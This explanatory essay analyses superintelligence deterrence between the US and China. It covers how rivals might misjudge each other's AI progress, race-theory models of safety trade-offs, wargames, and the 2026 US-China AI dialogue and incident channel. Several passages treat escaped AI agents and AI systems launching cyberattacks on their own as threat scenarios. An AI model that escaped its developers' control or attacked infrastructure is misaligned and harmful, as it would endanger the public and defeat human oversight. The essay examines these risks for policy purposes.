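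After the company doubled its power supply, the analyst put the probability of a bid for a decisive lead at 25%, enough to justify only an inspection. After the move to a military site, she raised it to 73%, enough to justify sabotage but not missiles. But when she assumed that such bids were rare, the same evidence gave only 19%. A country could therefore sabotage another's data centre because of an analyst's guess about how common such bids are.

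### Noticing the bid in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Counting chips and data centres would miss progress in algorithms like that behind DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it came too fast for them to report or happened in one of many laboratories spread over several sites. The spying itself could cause a crisis, because an agency that learns how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal its methods.

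In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage it, when China is only building a national cloud service. China might retaliate for an attack it had done nothing to provoke. The opposite error would be to fail to notice a new kind of model until its owner was too strong to stop. Knowing that both errors are possible, each government might attack early in case the other was about to attack.

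Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that spying on most AI companies is easy because it takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace chat program. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would help states avoid sabotaging data centres that only serve consumers. In time, AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it was complying, though they call this speculative.

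Reading engineers' messages would reveal more about a project's purpose than photographing its cooling towers. But according to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. If so, Washington would have to rely more on evidence from buildings and chips, which is the most likely to produce a false alarm. Inspections can't yet make up for this because most of the technical methods aren't ready.

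Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the later debate, including a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One answer to the problem of speed is that even an explosive improvement in AI would probably take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice. Critics also say that a state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never cross an obvious red line. The answer is that vague limits can still deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. A state that starts with small acts of sabotage can also show where its limits are as it goes.

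Delaney gives a 70% probability that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how the theory can look convincing at each step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

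Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. But a government that doesn't know about the sabotage won't be deterred by it. If both sides instead make their readiness to sabotage well known, as the paper also recommends, each will have reason to suspect the other whenever one of its own training runs fails.

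Better defences could also make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues that deterrence probably could not stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow development of the most advanced systems for a while.

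### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

MAIM depends on states knowing a good deal about each other's progress. Theorists have modeled races mathematically to study whether such knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team would hate to see a rival win safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

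If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the highest safety level the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk. If the leading team were any more cautious, the other team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

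The paper concludes that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams at full enmity, with each capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows either capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is about 67%, because close races are common and very dangerous. But real developers know a lot about their own models, and in this example the risk is already about 67% when each team knows only its own capability. Also learning the rival's capability doesn't change the average.

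Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They keep the trade-off between safety and speed and assume that a disaster would hurt everyone, but in their model a small lead makes a team more likely to win without guaranteeing it. The size of this advantage depends on how decisive the race is, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They find that rivals can be more cautious if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close.

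So whether to reveal a rival's position depends partly on what that position is, which nobody knows before looking. In September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In either model, a large lead that both sides believed in would give the leader room for caution. Trump instead concluded that a country so far ahead should neither open up nor slow down. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the US lead also made him more willing to hold talks.

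Both models also leave out sabotage. A government that learns its rival is far ahead might relax in the model of Emery-Xu and his colleagues, but under MAIM it would have the strongest reason to attack.

### What exercises add

In role-playing exercises, people have to choose a response without knowing the other side's plans. Intelligence Rising is a game in which players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described its lessons in 2024, drawing on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected who held the lead.

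These are the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, and the game's rules influenced which patterns could recur. For example, players will feel hurried in a game where AI can transform the world within an afternoon. The 43 groups also played under similar rules and had no real election or war to lose, so they are much weaker evidence than 43 real crises would be.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, they face destructive cyberattacks and at first do not know whether a foreign state, some other group or an AI system acting alone is responsible. The players' choice of response depended heavily on who was responsible. This fits the decision rule, because retaliating against a government that had also lost control of the system would be a very serious mistake. The exercise can't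 measure how often real leaders would make that mistake, because the organisers chose the scenario and how much the players knew.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to build a way to ask each other about their intentions. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

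*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides left much of the detail for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says they had to agree on a definition of a major risk, a list of reportable incidents, a deadline for reporting them and some consequence for staying silent.

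On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

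Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public results were two statements of principle and a promise.

| Outcome | Who announced it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI** | Bessent, in a television interview | Any written text; a way to check compliance |
| **AI must stay under human control, and the two countries should communicate more about its risks** | Xi, in the Chinese account of the meeting | Specific commitments |
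| **"Joint guardrails" on AI** | Trump, at a press briefing on 20 November | Their content, timetable and scope |

The military understanding, which sounds like the most important of these, did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies the understanding to "any military decisions" that AI makes and later only to launching a "major military operation". Only the second version would allow an army to let AI choose individual targets.

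Xi's words, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), support a general commitment to human control but don't confirm Bessent's more specific account. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding is broader, but observers have less written text to hold either side to.

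Trump's promise of guardrails was a change from September, when he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but it is weak evidence of a new American plan. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking, and the promise committed Trump to little while its content was unknown. His government had tightened chip restrictions three days before the meeting, which was a more definite act. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the talks did not mention chips, so that account doesn't show whether Xi objected in private.

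Officials had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, after the summit, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins"). The date shows that both sides intended to keep talking, but not that they had settled how the incident channel would work.

### What a message could correct

A channel is most useful when one side is about to act on a specific factual error that the other can quickly disprove. If an escaped AI agent reached a foreign power station, the country responsible could identify the system, say what it had been told to do and help stop it. That would not fully answer LaRoche's question of how to show that nobody had ordered the attack. Such a channel might also have helped before American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, since Beijing could have supplied the cargo documents.

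Officials might still have decided not to ask, because asking would have revealed to Beijing what American intelligence believed and given a guilty crew time to throw the cargo overboard. The other side may also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined.

Misjudgements about long-term aims are much harder to correct over a hotline. If Washington thinks Beijing is running a secret programme to build superintelligence, Beijing will deny it whether or not it's true, so its denial is weak evidence.

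Even an honest government can report only what it knows. Neither government is known to collect a full count of escaped AI agents, including minor cases, or records of how long developers took to notice them. Neither regularly publishes which unreleased models its companies are using internally. California has required large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, but they usually have 15 days to do so. A crisis as short as the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, could end before a report arrived.

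The Chinese commentary makes a related argument for mandatory reporting, which is that without a record of cases nobody can learn how these risks develop. Such a record would also make silence more informative. In the earlier example, developers noticed an escaped agent within a few days only 20% of the time, so the lack of a warning lowered the probability of an accident only from 50% to 46%. If better monitoring raised the detection rate to 90%, and governments still relayed four in five warnings, silence would lower the probability to 22%. A government that had a real accident would then have a strong reason to report it at once.
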